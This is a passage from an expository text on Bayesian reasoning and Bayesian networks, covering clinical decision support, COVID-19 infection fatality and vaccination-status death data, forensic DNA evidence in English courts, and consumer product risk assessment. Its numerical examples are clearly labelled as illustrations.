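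That assumption is correct if exactly one of the two explanations must be true, but often both or neither could be. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient has a 10% chance of tuberculosis and, independently, a 10% chance of lung cancer. An X-ray is abnormal in 90% of people with either disease or both, and in 10% of people with neither. An abnormal X-ray is equally likely with either disease, so the result does not favor either one. But it raises the probability of each from 10% to 36%, because the probability that the patient has neither falls from 81% to 32%.

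The likelihood ratio depends on which claims are compared. Between "only tuberculosis" and "only cancer" it is 1. Between "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis" it is 5, because 18% of people without tuberculosis have an abnormal film:

$$\frac{P(\text{abnormal} \mid \text{tuberculosis})}{P(\text{abnormal} \mid \text{no tuberculosis})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 5$$

An expert who accurately reports only a likelihood ratio of 1 may still lead a doctor or a court to discard useful evidence.

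A network gives the right answer here if each disease has its own variable. But a modeller can build the fallacy into the network by using a single variable called "cause" with two states, tuberculosis and cancer. The program then divides all the probability between them, and an abnormal film leaves both at 50%. The answer can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, so users need to check which possibilities the network allows.

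### Doctors and a network's explanation

A large network is too complicated to show as an event tree, but a program can still generate an explanation of the network's prediction. In a doctoral thesis at Queen Mary, *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Making* (2019), Kyrimi developed a way to do this and tried it with clinicians, using the network for clotting failure after injury.

The program removes each finding in turn and recalculates the prediction. In one illustration, six findings give a probability of 20%. Without the fourth finding it would be 11%, so that finding supports the prediction. Without the third it would be 27%, so that finding counts against it. The program lists the most important supporting and opposing findings, then shows how they affect hidden variables such as blood flow to the tissues. For one patient with an 11% risk, the supporting findings included a very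 low level of consciousness and bleeding in the chest. The opposing findings included normal lactate and good blood pressure.

This method is quick, but if either of two findings is enough to produce the prediction, removing one doesn't change the prediction, so the program may list neither.

Kyrimi showed ten real cases to 16 experienced clinicians. The clinicians first assessed each patient unaided, then saw the network's prediction, with the explanation in half of the cases. They rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 7, and Kyrimi counted 5 or more as high.

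| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 70 of 80 answers | 63 of 80 answers |
| Useful for confirming the clinician's assessment | 50 of 80 | 50 of 80 |
| Useful for revising it | 12 of 80 | 11 of 80 |

The explanation did not increase trust. Trust fell slightly, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The clinicians changed their risk estimates after seeing the network's output. For patients who had the condition, their estimates were higher with the explanation than without it (p = 0.048), but this is one borderline result among several tests. Their planned next steps did not change.

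The explanation seems to have been reasonable. In 71% of answers, it included at least half of the findings the clinicians had considered important. Clinicians rated it as clear in 62.5% of cases, though many found it wordy. One clinician asked whether a lactate of 4.5 would count against the condition and 4.6 in favour of it.

Kyrimi tested only cases that the network had predicted accurately, which favoured the network. Most of the predictions also matched what the clinicians expected, so an explanation could do little to raise trust or change a decision. An explanation may matter more when the network disagrees with the doctor, particularly when the network is wrong, because a good explanation should then help the doctor reject the prediction.

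### How many networks reach the clinic

For their scoping review, Kyrimi and colleagues searched six databases for abstracts that mentioned Bayesian networks or similar models together with "medical" or "clinical". They found 3,810 papers and kept 123. Most of the rest came from unrelated fields, were duplicates or fell outside 2012–2018. They also left out "naive" networks, which assume that all findings are independent once the diagnosis is known.

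Only 3 of the 123 papers tested whether a network had the potential to change clinical decisions. None measured whether a network did so in practice or showed that one was in clinical use. Kyrimi and colleagues say that fewer than 1% had a user interface, but they name six that did, which is about 5%. By either figure, doctors could not have used most of these networks in their existing form.

McLachlan, Dube and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Networks in Healthcare*, sorted the same collection by disease. Heart conditions, cancer, psychological disorders and lung disorders made up 59% of the total ("almost two-thirds" in the abstract). They suggest that networks may be overlooked in these fields, which already receive a lot of money and attention, or that people do not understand what networks can do. They test neither suggestion.

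They also describe a group of papers in which computer scientists and mathematicians used a disease mainly to illustrate a new method. Nobody should expect such models to reach a hospital, so counting every paper as an attempt at hospital use overstates the number of failures.

The 123 papers are not a full count, and the newest date from 2018, before the air ambulance study of the trauma network. *Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020), a preliminary review by the same group, refers to thousands of papers a year on healthcare networks. The later search would have missed any paper whose abstract named a disease but used neither "medical" nor "clinical". Companies may also use networks without publishing anything. The group's possible examples are Munin, a system for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, and the digital health company Babylon.

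### Distrust or lack of proven benefit

Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, looked for the reasons in 116 of the 123 papers, which describe 111 different systems. They grouped the barriers that the papers mention into six:

- poor or missing data
- clinicians' resistance to new technology
- models that clinicians do not find credible
- no demonstrated effect on clinical decisions
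- poor predictive accuracy
- no evidence that the model works on other patients

The 116 papers discussed benefits much more than barriers, and they seldom linked a barrier to a way of overcoming it. More importantly, the list of barriers reflects what model builders believe about the people who don't use their models. A survey of clinicians might give different reasons, and researchers whose model nobody adopted may prefer to blame resistance.

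The second and third barriers fit the view that doctors distrust calculations they cannot follow. The experiments on probability formats make this view plausible, because they show that most people cannot do even a simple Bayesian calculation.

In Kyrimi's experiment, however, clinicians gave high trust to 88% of the predictions without any explanation, and adding one did not increase their trust. Opacity therefore did not stop them from trusting the network, at least when it agreed with them, but they didn't need it to decide what to do. Kyrimi and colleagues write in the 2021 review that a system that rarely changes the user's decision will not be used, however accurate it is.

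Lack of proven benefit is the better-supported explanation. None of the 123 papers measured an effect in practice, so a cautious doctor had no evidence that using a network would help patients. A doctor would also have to spend time entering data, often without a usable interface. These obstacles would remain even if doctors completely trusted the calculation.

However, evidence is lacking partly because doctors rarely use the networks. Researchers cannot measure a network's effect on patients until some doctors use it, and doctors are reluctant to use it before someone has measured the effect. Marsden's proposed trial could solve this problem. If it included a third group of clinicians who saw the predictions with an explanation, it could also show whether the main obstacle is distrust or that the network adds little to what doctors already know. If it is distrust, the third group should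 follow the network more often than the clinicians who see only the predictions. If the network adds little, all three groups should treat patients in much the same way.

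## Population data: estimates made during the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020 nobody knew how many people had COVID-19, so nobody could say what share of them died. Fenton and Neil worked on this problem with the psychologist Magda Osman and the health informatics researcher Scott McLachlan. The trauma network's developers had not faced it, because they knew how many patients they had and soon learned which of them had the condition.

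### Who gets tested

Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 infection and death rates*, started from the UK's official figures of 33,722 confirmed cases and 2,921 deaths, a death rate of about 9%, compared with 0.74% in Germany. The UK was testing only people already in hospital with symptoms, which led to selection bias, the error that arises when the people in a sample differ systematically from the people the estimate is about. They compared the 9% figure to estimating how many British car owners have a Ford Fiesta by counting Fiesta owners among visitors to Ford showrooms.

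They proposed a causal network that links infections to official statistics. Some infected people develop serious symptoms. A testing policy determines who gets a test, the test may be wrong, and a reporting policy determines which deaths count. As in the measurement idiom, the network represents a person's true state separately from the recorded one. The paper contains only the diagram, because the group was still collecting data for the network's probability tables.

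A made-up example shows how much testing policy matters. In a population of a million, 50,000 people are infected and 400 of them die, so the true fatality rate is 0.8%. 5,000 of the infected people develop serious symptoms, including all who die, and another 5,000 people have similar symptoms from other illnesses. The test misses 20% of infected people and gives a false positive for 1% of uninfected people.

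| Who gets a test | Tests | Positive results | Deaths among them | Apparent fatality rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with serious symptoms | 10,000 | 4,050 | 320 | 7.9% |
| The same people, plus half of the other infected people and 100,000 uninfected contacts | 132,500 | 23,050 | 320 | 1.4% |

Two countries with the same epidemic would therefore report rates that differ almost sixfold.

The opposite error, underestimating the fatality rate, is also possible. In *Bayesian adjustment for preferential testing in estimating infection fatality rates* (2020), Campbell, de Valpine and colleagues describe a naive correction that applies the share of positive tests to the whole population. In the first row that share is 40.5%, which implies 405,000 infections and a fatality rate of 0.08%, a tenth of the true rate.

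Testing people at random avoids both errors. Among 10,000 randomly chosen people, 500 would be infected and 495 would test positive, 95 of them wrongly. Anyone who knows the test's error rates can calculate the true infection rate of 5%. Fenton and colleagues called for random testing for this reason, though they warned that people who suspect they are ill are more likely to volunteer.

### Six antibody surveys

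By May 2020 researchers had begun to survey populations with antibody tests, which can detect a past infection even in people who never felt ill. Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian network analysis of Covid-19 data reveals higher infection prevalence rates*, combined six such surveys with data on test accuracy and deaths. If π is the share of people who have been infected, the probability of a positive test is

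$$p = \pi(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - \pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The network runs this backwards, from the number of positive tests to π. It then multiplies π by the population to get the number of infections, and divides the deaths by that number to get the infection fatality rate.

The error rates are uncertain too. The manufacturer's test assumed for England and Wales had missed none of 29 infected samples, but 29 is too few to show that it never misses one. The network starts with every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 29 detections and no misses, its average estimate of the false negative rate is 1 in 31, or about 3%.

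| Place | Positive tests | Estimated share infected | Deaths | Most likely fatality rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara, California | 50 of 3,330 | 0.9% | 94 | 0.4% |
| Kobe, Japan | 22 of 521 | 4.0% | 10 | 0.015% |
| Gangelt, Germany | 75 of 500 | 16.2% | 7 | 0.3% |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 64 of 200 | 28% | 39 | 0.3% |
| England and Wales | 50 of 1,000 | 5.1% | 23,554 | 0.8% |
| Spain | 3,049 of 50,983 | 5.7% | 27,888 | 1.0% |

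(Neil and colleagues print Kobe's rate as 0.001%, but their own decimal, 0.00015, is 0.015%.)

Estimated infections outnumbered reported cases in every place studied, from 11 times as many in Spain to 881 times as many in Kobe. Correcting for test errors made the most difference in Santa Clara. The test used there had given positive results for 2 of 371 uninfected samples, and at that rate about 18 of the survey's 50 positives would be false. The network's 95% interval for the share infected there runs from 0.09% to 1.65%, so the survey provides little information about the fatality rate.

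For four of the six places, applying the formula to the listed inputs gives almost the same share infected as the paper reports. For Kobe and Spain it gives about 5% and 7%, compared with the paper's 4.0% and 5.7%, so those two estimates either use other inputs or contain a mistake.

#### Disputed inputs

The network has no variable for who took part in a survey, although selection was the main subject of the group's first paper. The Santa Clara researchers had recruited people through Facebook, and the Chelsea researchers had tested whoever was available. Neil and colleagues inferred the England and Wales figure of 50 in 1,000 from a newspaper's account of remarks by the Chief Medical Officer, and assumed which test the survey had used. They disclose both assumptions.

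They tried to allow for such doubts with "virtual evidence", which replaces an observed number with a range of possible ones. For Santa Clara and Chelsea, they treated every number of positives from 1 up to the observed number as equally likely. The most likely fatality rates hardly changed, but the averages rose to 2.2% and 1.2%.

For England and Wales, they replaced the 23,554 reported deaths with a triangular distribution from 5,000 to 30,000 that peaks at 10,000. This lowered the most likely fatality rate from 0.8% to 0.4%. The drop follows from the assumed peak, since 10,000 deaths among 2.84 million infections is 0.35%. They say that death counts can be too high or, when infections go undiagnosed, too low, but their distribution puts most of its weight far below the official count. The same change for Spain lowered its rate from 1.0% to 0.4%.

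Their main range of 0.3% to 0.5% comes from these adjusted results. They conclude that a rate above 1% "looks remote", but their unadjusted 95% interval for Spain is 0.99% to 1.22%, nearly all of it above 1%.

They also suggest that COVID-19 may have been much less deadly than influenza in the winter of 1999/2000, when influenza killed 4.8% of reported cases. This compares deaths per infection with deaths per reported case, the mistake their first paper warned against. However, they concede that the true influenza rate must be significantly lower because nobody routinely surveys for influenza antibodies.

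### Checks against later estimates

Spain provides the best check because its national survey sampled households at random. *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Spain (ENE-COVID)* (2020) reports the survey's first round, for which researchers selected 35,883 households and began testing on 27 April. An NHS summary of the paper gives the share with antibodies as 5.0% by a rapid test and 4.6% by a laboratory test, somewhat below the network's 5.7%.

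A later analysis, *Infection fatality risk for SARS-CoV-2 in community dwelling population of Spain*, estimated 2.3 million infections among people living outside institutions, ten times the number of confirmed cases that Neil and colleagues had used. It put the fatality risk at 0.8% counting confirmed COVID-19 deaths and 1.1% counting all deaths above the normal level. The network's unadjusted estimate of 1.0% lies between the two, while its adjusted estimate of 0.4% is half the lower one. Excess deaths also outnumbered confirmed deaths, so at least in Spain the official figures were more likely too low than too high. The analysis found COVID-19 deadlier than seasonal influenza.

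Estimates pooled over many places are lower. Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, found a median of 0.27% across 51 locations, with a range of zero to 1.63%. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *Inferring the COVID-19 infection fatality rate in the community-dwelling population*, estimated 0.31% for a typical population outside institutions, with an interval of 0.16% to 0.53%. For Europe, Campbell and colleagues had estimated 0.53%, with an interval of 0.39% to 0.69%. The 0.3% to 0.5% range of Neil and colleagues is therefore reasonable as an average over many countries. But the infection fatality rate varied widely between places, so the average does not justify the adjustment for Spain.

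Campbell and colleagues also explain why a better algorithm cannot remove the problem. Each place has three unknowns: the share of people infected, the fatality rate, and how much more likely infected people are to be tested. The data include only two numbers for each place, the share of tests that are positive and the deaths per head.

Suppose that 10% of tests are positive and 400 people per million die. If testing is random, 10% of people are infected and the fatality rate is 0.4%. If infected people are about six times as likely to get a test, Campbell and colleagues' model implies that only 1.7% are infected and that the fatality rate is 2.3%. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so only the prior or other evidence can distinguish them in a Bayesian model. Campbell and colleagues used both a prior assumption that fatality rates vary only modestly between places and surveys they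 took to be representative.

### Personal risk, and a second team

A network can also estimate one person's risk. *A Bayesian network model for personalised COVID19 risk assessment and contact tracing* describes one that Fenton, McLachlan and colleagues built for a smartphone app. Arrows run from recent contacts to infection, from infection and risk factors such as age to the severity of disease, and from the disease to symptoms and test results. Influenza and other conditions can also cause the symptoms. The app would send only the user's location and probability of infection to a central server.

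In a simplified version, the probability of mild COVID-19 is 2.51% for a random person and 42.2% for someone aged 50 to 65 who has a cough and has lost their sense of taste and smell. Because the result depends on the base rate, the second figure would drop to roughly 7% if infections fell tenfold, so the developers would have to keep updating the network as the epidemic changed. Unlike the population network, this one uses fixed error rates for tests, which Fenton and colleagues consider a reasonable simplification for predictions about individuals.

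A group at Monash University in Australia used the same kind of network independently. *Causal knowledge engineering* (Mascaro, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group questioned experts in online workshops between March and July 2020. They built causal networks of testing and diagnosis, of how the infection develops in the body, and of complications in severe cases. They left modelling the spread of the disease to others and did not expect the networks to be used directly in clinics. The networks were a store of causal knowledge for building later models once good data arrived. Their work shows that other teams can use the approach under pressure, but it does not test Fenton and Neil's estimates.

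### Deaths by vaccination status

From November 2021 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published death rates in England by vaccination status. Fenton and Neil disputed these figures in a series of papers and posts with several co-authors. In a letter to the Office for Statistics Regulation, Fenton, Neil and colleagues claimed that the ONS had misclassified many people who died shortly after vaccination as unvaccinated, systematically undercounted deaths in the first two weeks, and greatly underestimated the number of unvaccinated people. They asked the ONS to withdraw the data.

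Misclassification of this kind could distort the results. Consider a hypothetical vaccine that does nothing, in a population where one person in 10,000 dies each week. Half a million people are unvaccinated and half a million are vaccinated, 200,000 of them in the past two weeks. About 50 people die in each group in a week, and 20 of the vaccinated dead had their dose recently. If officials record those 20 deaths as unvaccinated but still count the 200,000 people as vaccinated, the weekly death rates become 14 per 100,000 for the unvaccinated and 6 per 100,000 for the vaccinated, so the vaccine appears to prevent 57% of deaths. If officials also counted those 200,000 people as unvaccinated, both rates would be 10 per 100,000.

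COVID Data Science's *Vaccine insights from English population-wide COVID/non-COVID deaths*, a detailed critique of Fenton and Neil's first paper on the subject, points out that the ONS defined "unvaccinated" as having received no dose and put people within 21 days of a dose in a separate group. Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, replied to the letter in *ONS Deaths by Vaccination Status statistics*. He found no evidence of systematic undercounting, and wrote that the ONS does receive data on deaths within two weeks of a dose and counts them as deaths of vaccinated people.

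The worry had some basis, however. Diamond (2024) reports in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Ian Diamond*, written for the UK's COVID-19 inquiry when he was National Statistician, that NHS England sent the ONS an additional list of people who had died soon after vaccination but were missing from the main vaccination register. The ONS used this list to correct their vaccination status.

#### Healthier people get vaccinated

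Fenton and Neil's case relied mostly on death rates that looked wrong to them. *New ONS report on deaths by vaccination* noted that the death rate from causes other than COVID-19 was twice as high in unvaccinated people as in vaccinated people, and called this "not credible". *Official mortality data for England reveal systematic undercounting of deaths* reported that the data were missing more than 26,000 deaths that should have occurred within two weeks of a first dose.

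Humpherson gave two other explanations for missing deaths. The data covered only the roughly 79% of the population who had answered the 2011 census and were registered with a family doctor. Also, people who are ill tend to postpone vaccination, so those who have just had a dose are unusually healthy. This "healthy vaccinee" effect lowers the death rate soon after a dose and raises it among people still waiting.

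The effect can be large. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 elderly people are gravely ill and have a 20% chance of dying within a month, compared with 0.2% for the others. A vaccine with no effect on survival is given to 75% of the gravely ill and 90% of the others. Even with no deaths misclassified, the monthly death rate is then 1.16% among the unvaccinated, more than twice the 0.53% among the vaccinated.

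According to COVID Data Science, Fenton and Neil's first paper moved all non-COVID deaths above a baseline rate from the unvaccinated group to people with one dose, and did the same from one dose to two. In the example above, this would move 58 of the 120 deaths among the unvaccinated to the vaccinated group, even though every record was correct. The method assumes that the groups are equally healthy, so it treats any difference in health as an error in the records. On this basis, Fenton and Neil concluded that vaccination caused a wave of deaths at the start and did nothing to prevent deaths from COVID-19.

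Some of the data can distinguish the two explanations. Among people aged 18 to 39, those vaccinated early in 2021 had two to three times the death risk of the rest of their age group. The government had given priority to people with serious health conditions, so selection would raise the death rate among those vaccinated early, whereas moving vaccinated deaths into the unvaccinated group would lower it. Selection also explains why the gap changes over time. The ONS's *Deaths involving COVID-19 by vaccination status, England* (2023) reports that death rates from other causes were by then broadly similar for people with a booster and people with no dose, but that boosted people had been less likely to die from COVID-19 since September 2021. If boosted people died less often from COVID-19 only because they were healthier, they should also have died less often from other causes.

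Official statisticians did not claim that these rates measured the vaccines' effectiveness. Diamond writes that the rates are adjusted for age but not for health, occupation or ethnicity. Humpherson agreed with Fenton and Neil that the sample did not represent the whole population, and asked the ONS to state more clearly what the figures were for. *Deaths by vaccination status, England* (2023) also lists a correction to how the ONS had added up the time people spent in each group after a fourth dose. The figures were therefore a poor basis for strong claims for or against the vaccines' effectiveness, but their flaws do not show that the vaccines failed.

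ONS researchers examined vaccine safety more directly. Diamond reports that they found no increase in deaths among young people in the weeks after an mRNA vaccine. They found about six extra cardiac deaths per 100,000 women and girls aged 12 to 29 after a first dose of a non-mRNA vaccine, and many of these recipients were clinically vulnerable. In the 12 weeks after a positive COVID-19 test, there were about eight extra deaths per 100,000 unvaccinated people aged 12 to 29 and two per 100,000 vaccinated. These results also depend on complete records of deaths soon after vaccination, so they cannot fully settle the dispute over the records.

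### Where the disagreement enters the calculation

In Bayes' theorem, the dispute can be expressed as a disagreement about how likely a twofold gap in other deaths would be if the ONS had classified deaths correctly. Suppose both sides start with a 10% probability that it misclassified deaths on a large scale, and both put the probability of such a gap at 90% if it had. Someone who thinks the gap would arise only 5% of the time with correct records gets a likelihood ratio of 18 and a 67% posterior probability of misclassification. Someone who thinks healthy vaccinees would produce the gap 60% of the time even with correct records gets a ratio of 1.5 and a posterior of 14%.

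Both calculations are correct, but they use different probabilities of seeing the gap if the records are right. That probability depends on how much healthier vaccinated people are, which cannot be derived mathematically. In their first pandemic paper, Fenton and Neil insisted that a model should include how people come to be in the data, but their adjustment in the vaccine dispute left this out.

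Checking the records directly would be more informative than arguing further about plausible death rates. Diamond says the vaccination data linked to death registrations remain available to approved researchers outside the ONS.

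## Worked models outside medicine: court evidence and product safety

Jurors must infer whether a defendant committed a crime, and regulators must infer how dangerous a product is. Like doctors, both reason from imperfect evidence to something they cannot observe, so Fenton, Neil and their colleagues model all three problems with the same idioms.

| | Patient | Suspect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
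| Hidden state | Disease | Whether the suspect committed the crime | True rate of dangerous faults |
| Evidence | Symptoms, test results | DNA reports, testimony | Test records, injury reports |
| What makes the evidence unreliable | A blurred film | Laboratory mistakes, lying witnesses | Tests unlike normal use |
| What makes the hidden state more likely | Risk factors | Motive, opportunity | Careless manufacturing |

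Most of the published models for courts and products are worked examples, in which the modellers choose the numbers, enter the evidence and report the result. Readers can see how the conclusion follows from the assumptions and how it changes when they alter one. These examples cannot show that the method is accurate across many cases, because nobody compares the results with the truth, as researchers did for hundreds of patients with the trauma network.

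### The prosecutor's fallacy

Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, imagine a crime on an island. Scientists recover a partial profile from DNA the criminal left. About one person in 100 shares this profile. Fred, who lives on the island with 1,000 other people, matches it.

If the DNA is not Fred's, the probability that he matches is 1%. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that the probability that the DNA is not Fred's is only 1%. About 10 of the other islanders also match, so Fred is one of about 11 people who could have left the DNA, and the probability that it is his is 9%. People who answered 95% to the Harvard question made the same mistake.

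The likelihood ratio of the match is 100, because Fred is certain to match if the DNA is his. For a fuller profile that one person in 10 million shares, the ratio is 10 million. On the island, that ratio gives odds of 10,000 to 1 that the DNA is Fred's. But if 60 million other people could have left it, the odds are still 6 to 1 that it is not his.

Even if a DNA match is certain, it shows only that the DNA is Fred's. He may have left it on an innocent visit, so a network needs a separate variable for whether he committed the crime.

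### Laboratory errors

A reported match is a measurement, so it depends on the accuracy of the laboratory as well as on whose DNA it is. Suppose that a full profile has a one-in-a-million chance of matching an unrelated person, and that the laboratory wrongly reports a match for one in 1,000 samples that do not match. If the DNA is not the suspect's, the probability of a reported match is

$$0.000001 + 0.999999 \times 0.001 \approx 0.001001$$

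If the laboratory always reports a true match, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.001001, or about 1,000 instead of a million. With 10,000 other possible sources, the probability that the DNA is the suspect's falls from 99% to 9%.

A more detailed profile would not help, because nearly all false matches come from mistakes. Even if only one person in a billion shared the profile, the ratio would stay at about 1,000. A second test would raise the ratio to about 500,000 if its errors were independent of the first test's. If somebody had swapped the samples before either test, the second result would add nothing, as with two X-rays from the same faulty machine.

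Errors matter less when the evidence is weak. When Fenton and Neil add uncertainty about how investigators collected the DNA at the crime scene, the likelihood ratio drops only from 100 to 94.79. The likelihood ratio is the network's posterior odds divided by its prior odds, so a modeller can set the prior to 50% and read the ratio directly from the posterior odds.

DNA experts usually compare the prosecution's claim with the alternative that the DNA came from somebody *unrelated* to the defendant. Fenton and Neil also criticise this alternative because it leaves out relatives. If the only other suspect were a brother with a one-in-10,000 chance of sharing the profile (an illustrative figure), the likelihood ratio would be 10,000 instead of a million. A likelihood ratio measures the value of evidence for a claim only if the alternative covers every way the claim could be false, as in the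 tuberculosis and cancer example.

### Combining witnesses with DNA

An eyewitness who recognises Fred adds to the case against him. Fenton and Neil assume that the witness does so with probability 50% if the DNA is his and 10% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 5. If the witness already knows about the DNA match, these probabilities rise to 90% and 30%, and the ratio falls to 3. Multiplying by 100 for the DNA gives:

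| | Witness has not heard about the match | Witness knows about the match |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises Fred | 500 | 300 |
| Does not recognise Fred | 56 | 14 |

Once the match is known, an identification helps the prosecution less and a failure to recognise Fred helps the defence more. A lawyer who multiplied the separate ratios would miss both effects.

Fenton, Neil and Lagnado have built legal idioms for patterns like this. In their alibi model, guilt affects whether the testimony is honest, because a guilty person has more reason to lie. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of guilty defendants offer a false alibi and 5% of innocent ones do. Proof that the alibi is false then removes its support for innocence and is also evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio of 8. They treat the arrows as the main part of a legal model and the probabilities as secondary, so lawyers can use the diagram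 to discuss which pieces of evidence depend on each other before anyone proposes a number.

### *R v Adams* and *R v T*

English judges have resisted this approach. In *R v Adams*, a rape case from the 1990s, the prosecution relied on a DNA match. The reported chance that a random person would match was one in 200 million, though the defence argued it could be as high as one in 2 million. The victim had failed to pick out Adams at an identity parade, and a former girlfriend gave him an alibi. The defence had an expert teach the jury Bayes' theorem so that jurors could weigh this evidence against the DNA.

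The expert suggested that the identification evidence had a 10% probability if Adams was guilty and 90% if he was innocent, making it nine times as likely if he was innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds of guilt were 1 to 200,000 and that the alibi evidence was twice as likely if he was innocent. The odds of guilt before the DNA evidence are then 1 to 3.6 million. The DNA match raises the probability of guilt to 98% using the prosecution's figure, but only to 36% using the defence's. The verdict could therefore depend on the dispute over the DNA figures, even though both are so small that the difference may look unimportant.

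The Court of Appeal quashed Adams's conviction and ordered a retrial, where a second jury also heard about Bayes' theorem and convicted him again. His second appeal failed. The court thought the theorem distracted jurors from their proper task and drew them into needless complexity.

In *R v T* (2010), an expert used likelihood ratios to compare shoe marks at the scene with the defendant's trainers. According to Open University course material, the marks showed damage that did not correspond to the trainers, which should have counted in the defendant's favour. The expert gave this mismatch a ratio of 1, so it had no effect on the combined evidence. If the mismatch were ten times as likely with a different pair of shoes, the correct ratio would be 0.1, and the combined evidence against the defendant would be ten times weaker.

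The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction. According to a case summary collected on Pearltrees, the court held that experts could not realistically calculate probabilities for most footwear evidence, and that they should not use Bayes' theorem or likelihood ratios for evidence other than DNA. The ruling did not apply to DNA evidence, although some newspapers reported that judges had banned Bayes' theorem from British courts.

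The legal scholar William Thompson, quoted by the Open University, called the judgment "an inept judicial opinion that creates bad law". The court's concern about data was reasonable, because nobody has surveyed shoe soles as carefully as DNA profiles. But an expert who says only that the marks give "moderate support" still has to judge how common such marks are. Writing down a ratio for each feature makes a mistake like the one about the damage easier to find.

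Some statisticians defended likelihood ratios by arguing that the "Bayesian approach" does not necessarily involve Bayes' theorem. Fenton and Neil think this is a mistake, because an expert would have to explain the theorem if a judge asked why the ratio measures the strength of evidence.

### A prior for guilt

Judges also worry about the prior, because assigning a probability of guilt before any evidence seems to conflict with the presumption of innocence. An expert can avoid choosing a prior by reporting only the likelihood ratio, but jurors still need one. In Fred's case, the same ratio can make him almost certainly the source or probably not, depending on the prior.

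Fenton and his colleagues base the prior on opportunity, meaning how many people could have been at the scene. They use this prior to model a Dutch homicide in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018), and claim that it makes their analysis less subjective. I think it does, since lawyers can argue more usefully about a head count than about a feeling of suspicion. But the count can be uncertain too, and the prior odds differ about tenfold depending on whether 20 or 200 people could have been in a wood.

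The mathematician Ronald Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, replied that a Bayesian analysis of a full case is not feasible because there is no sound way to assign many of the probabilities. He still thinks Bayesian reasoning can help people avoid some mistakes, such as ignoring how often evidence would be absent even if a claim were true. Risinger (2013), in *Reservations about likelihood ratios (and some other aspects of forensic 'Bayesianism')*, likewise accepts the theorem but doubts how much forensic scientists can achieve with "subjective" probabilities.

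These objections are stronger against a network for a whole trial than against one for a DNA test. Laboratories can measure their error rates by testing samples from known sources, but nobody can run a similar check on the probability that this defendant's girlfriend would lie.

Fenton and Neil have changed how they model whole legal cases. They used to put all the competing arguments into one network, but *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian networks* (2019), a post on their blog Probability and Law, concedes that this may not always be sensible. In *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* (2019), Neil, Fenton and colleagues keep rival models separate and compare them, with the option of averaging their results.

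For example, suppose a court gives the prosecution's and defence's models equal weight at first. If the evidence has a probability of 2% under the prosecution's model and 0.5% under the defence's, the weights become 80% and 20%. If the models put the probability of guilt at 95% and 30%, the weighted average is 82%. A juror should see all three probabilities of guilt, because the average alone doesn't show how much the two sides disagree.

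Networks may be more useful to lawyers preparing a case than to juries. *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* (Smit, Lagnado and colleagues, 2016) offers a framework for deciding whether new forensic evidence justifies an appeal. In the case that prompted it, a court had convicted the defendant mainly on audio evidence, and a later analysis found sounds that nobody had considered at the trial. Fenton and Neil's event trees in the negligence claim also mainly helped the lawyers.

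Courts have therefore accepted part of the method. Experts report likelihood ratios for DNA, and professional guidelines recommend them, but English courts have not adopted Bayesian networks for weighing whole cases. Fenton and Neil blame misunderstandings among lawyers, too much reliance on the likelihood ratio and the failure to use modern software. Meester's objection suggests that missing probabilities are another reason, since better software would not supply them.

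### How regulators assess products

According to Hunte, Neil and Fenton's *A causal Bayesian network approach for consumer product safety and risk assessment* (2021), UK and EU regulators have identified about 2,000 dangerous non-food products a year since 2012. The regulators mostly use a method called RAPEX, named after the EU's rapid alert system, now called Safety Gate.

The assessor imagines how a product might injure somebody and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If an axe has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking, a broken piece has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting the user, and a piece that hits the user has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting the head, the probability of a head injury is 1 in 10,000. The assessor rates the injury from 1 (first aid) to 4 (death or loss of a limb), then uses a table to convert the severity and probability into a risk level from "low" to "serious". The assessor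 repeats the process with other numbers to see whether the risk level changes.

Hunte, Neil and Fenton (2020), in *Product risk assessment*, criticise RAPEX for using single numbers where the true values are uncertain, particularly for new products without test data. RAPEX also has no systematic way to consider where the data came from. A lack of reported accidents may only mean that people don't report them, and a run of accidents may come from testing a product far beyond its intended use.

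They also criticize RAPEX for not accounting for how often people use a product, what precautions they take, how much risk they accept for its benefits, or how the product wears out. This is slightly unfair, because RAPEX tells assessors to identify vulnerable users, and an assessor could add a step to the injury scenario for a parent who fails to intervene. But RAPEX leaves such steps to the assessor, while the network has variables for them.

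The network starts with the probability of a dangerous fault each time somebody uses the product. If testers see one fault in 2,000 uses, and every fault rate was equally likely before testing, the average estimate is 2 in 2,002, or 0.1%. If the tests resembled normal use, the network keeps this estimate. If the testing was poor, the average rises to 2%, an increase based on the modellers' judgement.

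The network estimates the number of injuries from this rate, the manufacturer's record and the way people use the product. It then combines the risk with the product's usefulness to estimate whether users would tolerate the risk.

### A teddy bear

Hunte and colleagues consider a teddy bear with a small part, such as an eye, that a child under three might swallow. In testing, the part came off once in 5,000 uses. They assume that if it comes off and nobody intervenes, there is a 10% chance of a major injury and a 20% chance of a minor one. There are 20,000 bears, and the manufacturer has a good record. The table shows one year under two patterns of use.

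| | Heavy use | Light use |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per child | 4,000 | 200 |
| Chance that a parent intervenes | None | 80% |
| Major injuries among 20,000 bears | 1,387 | 35 |
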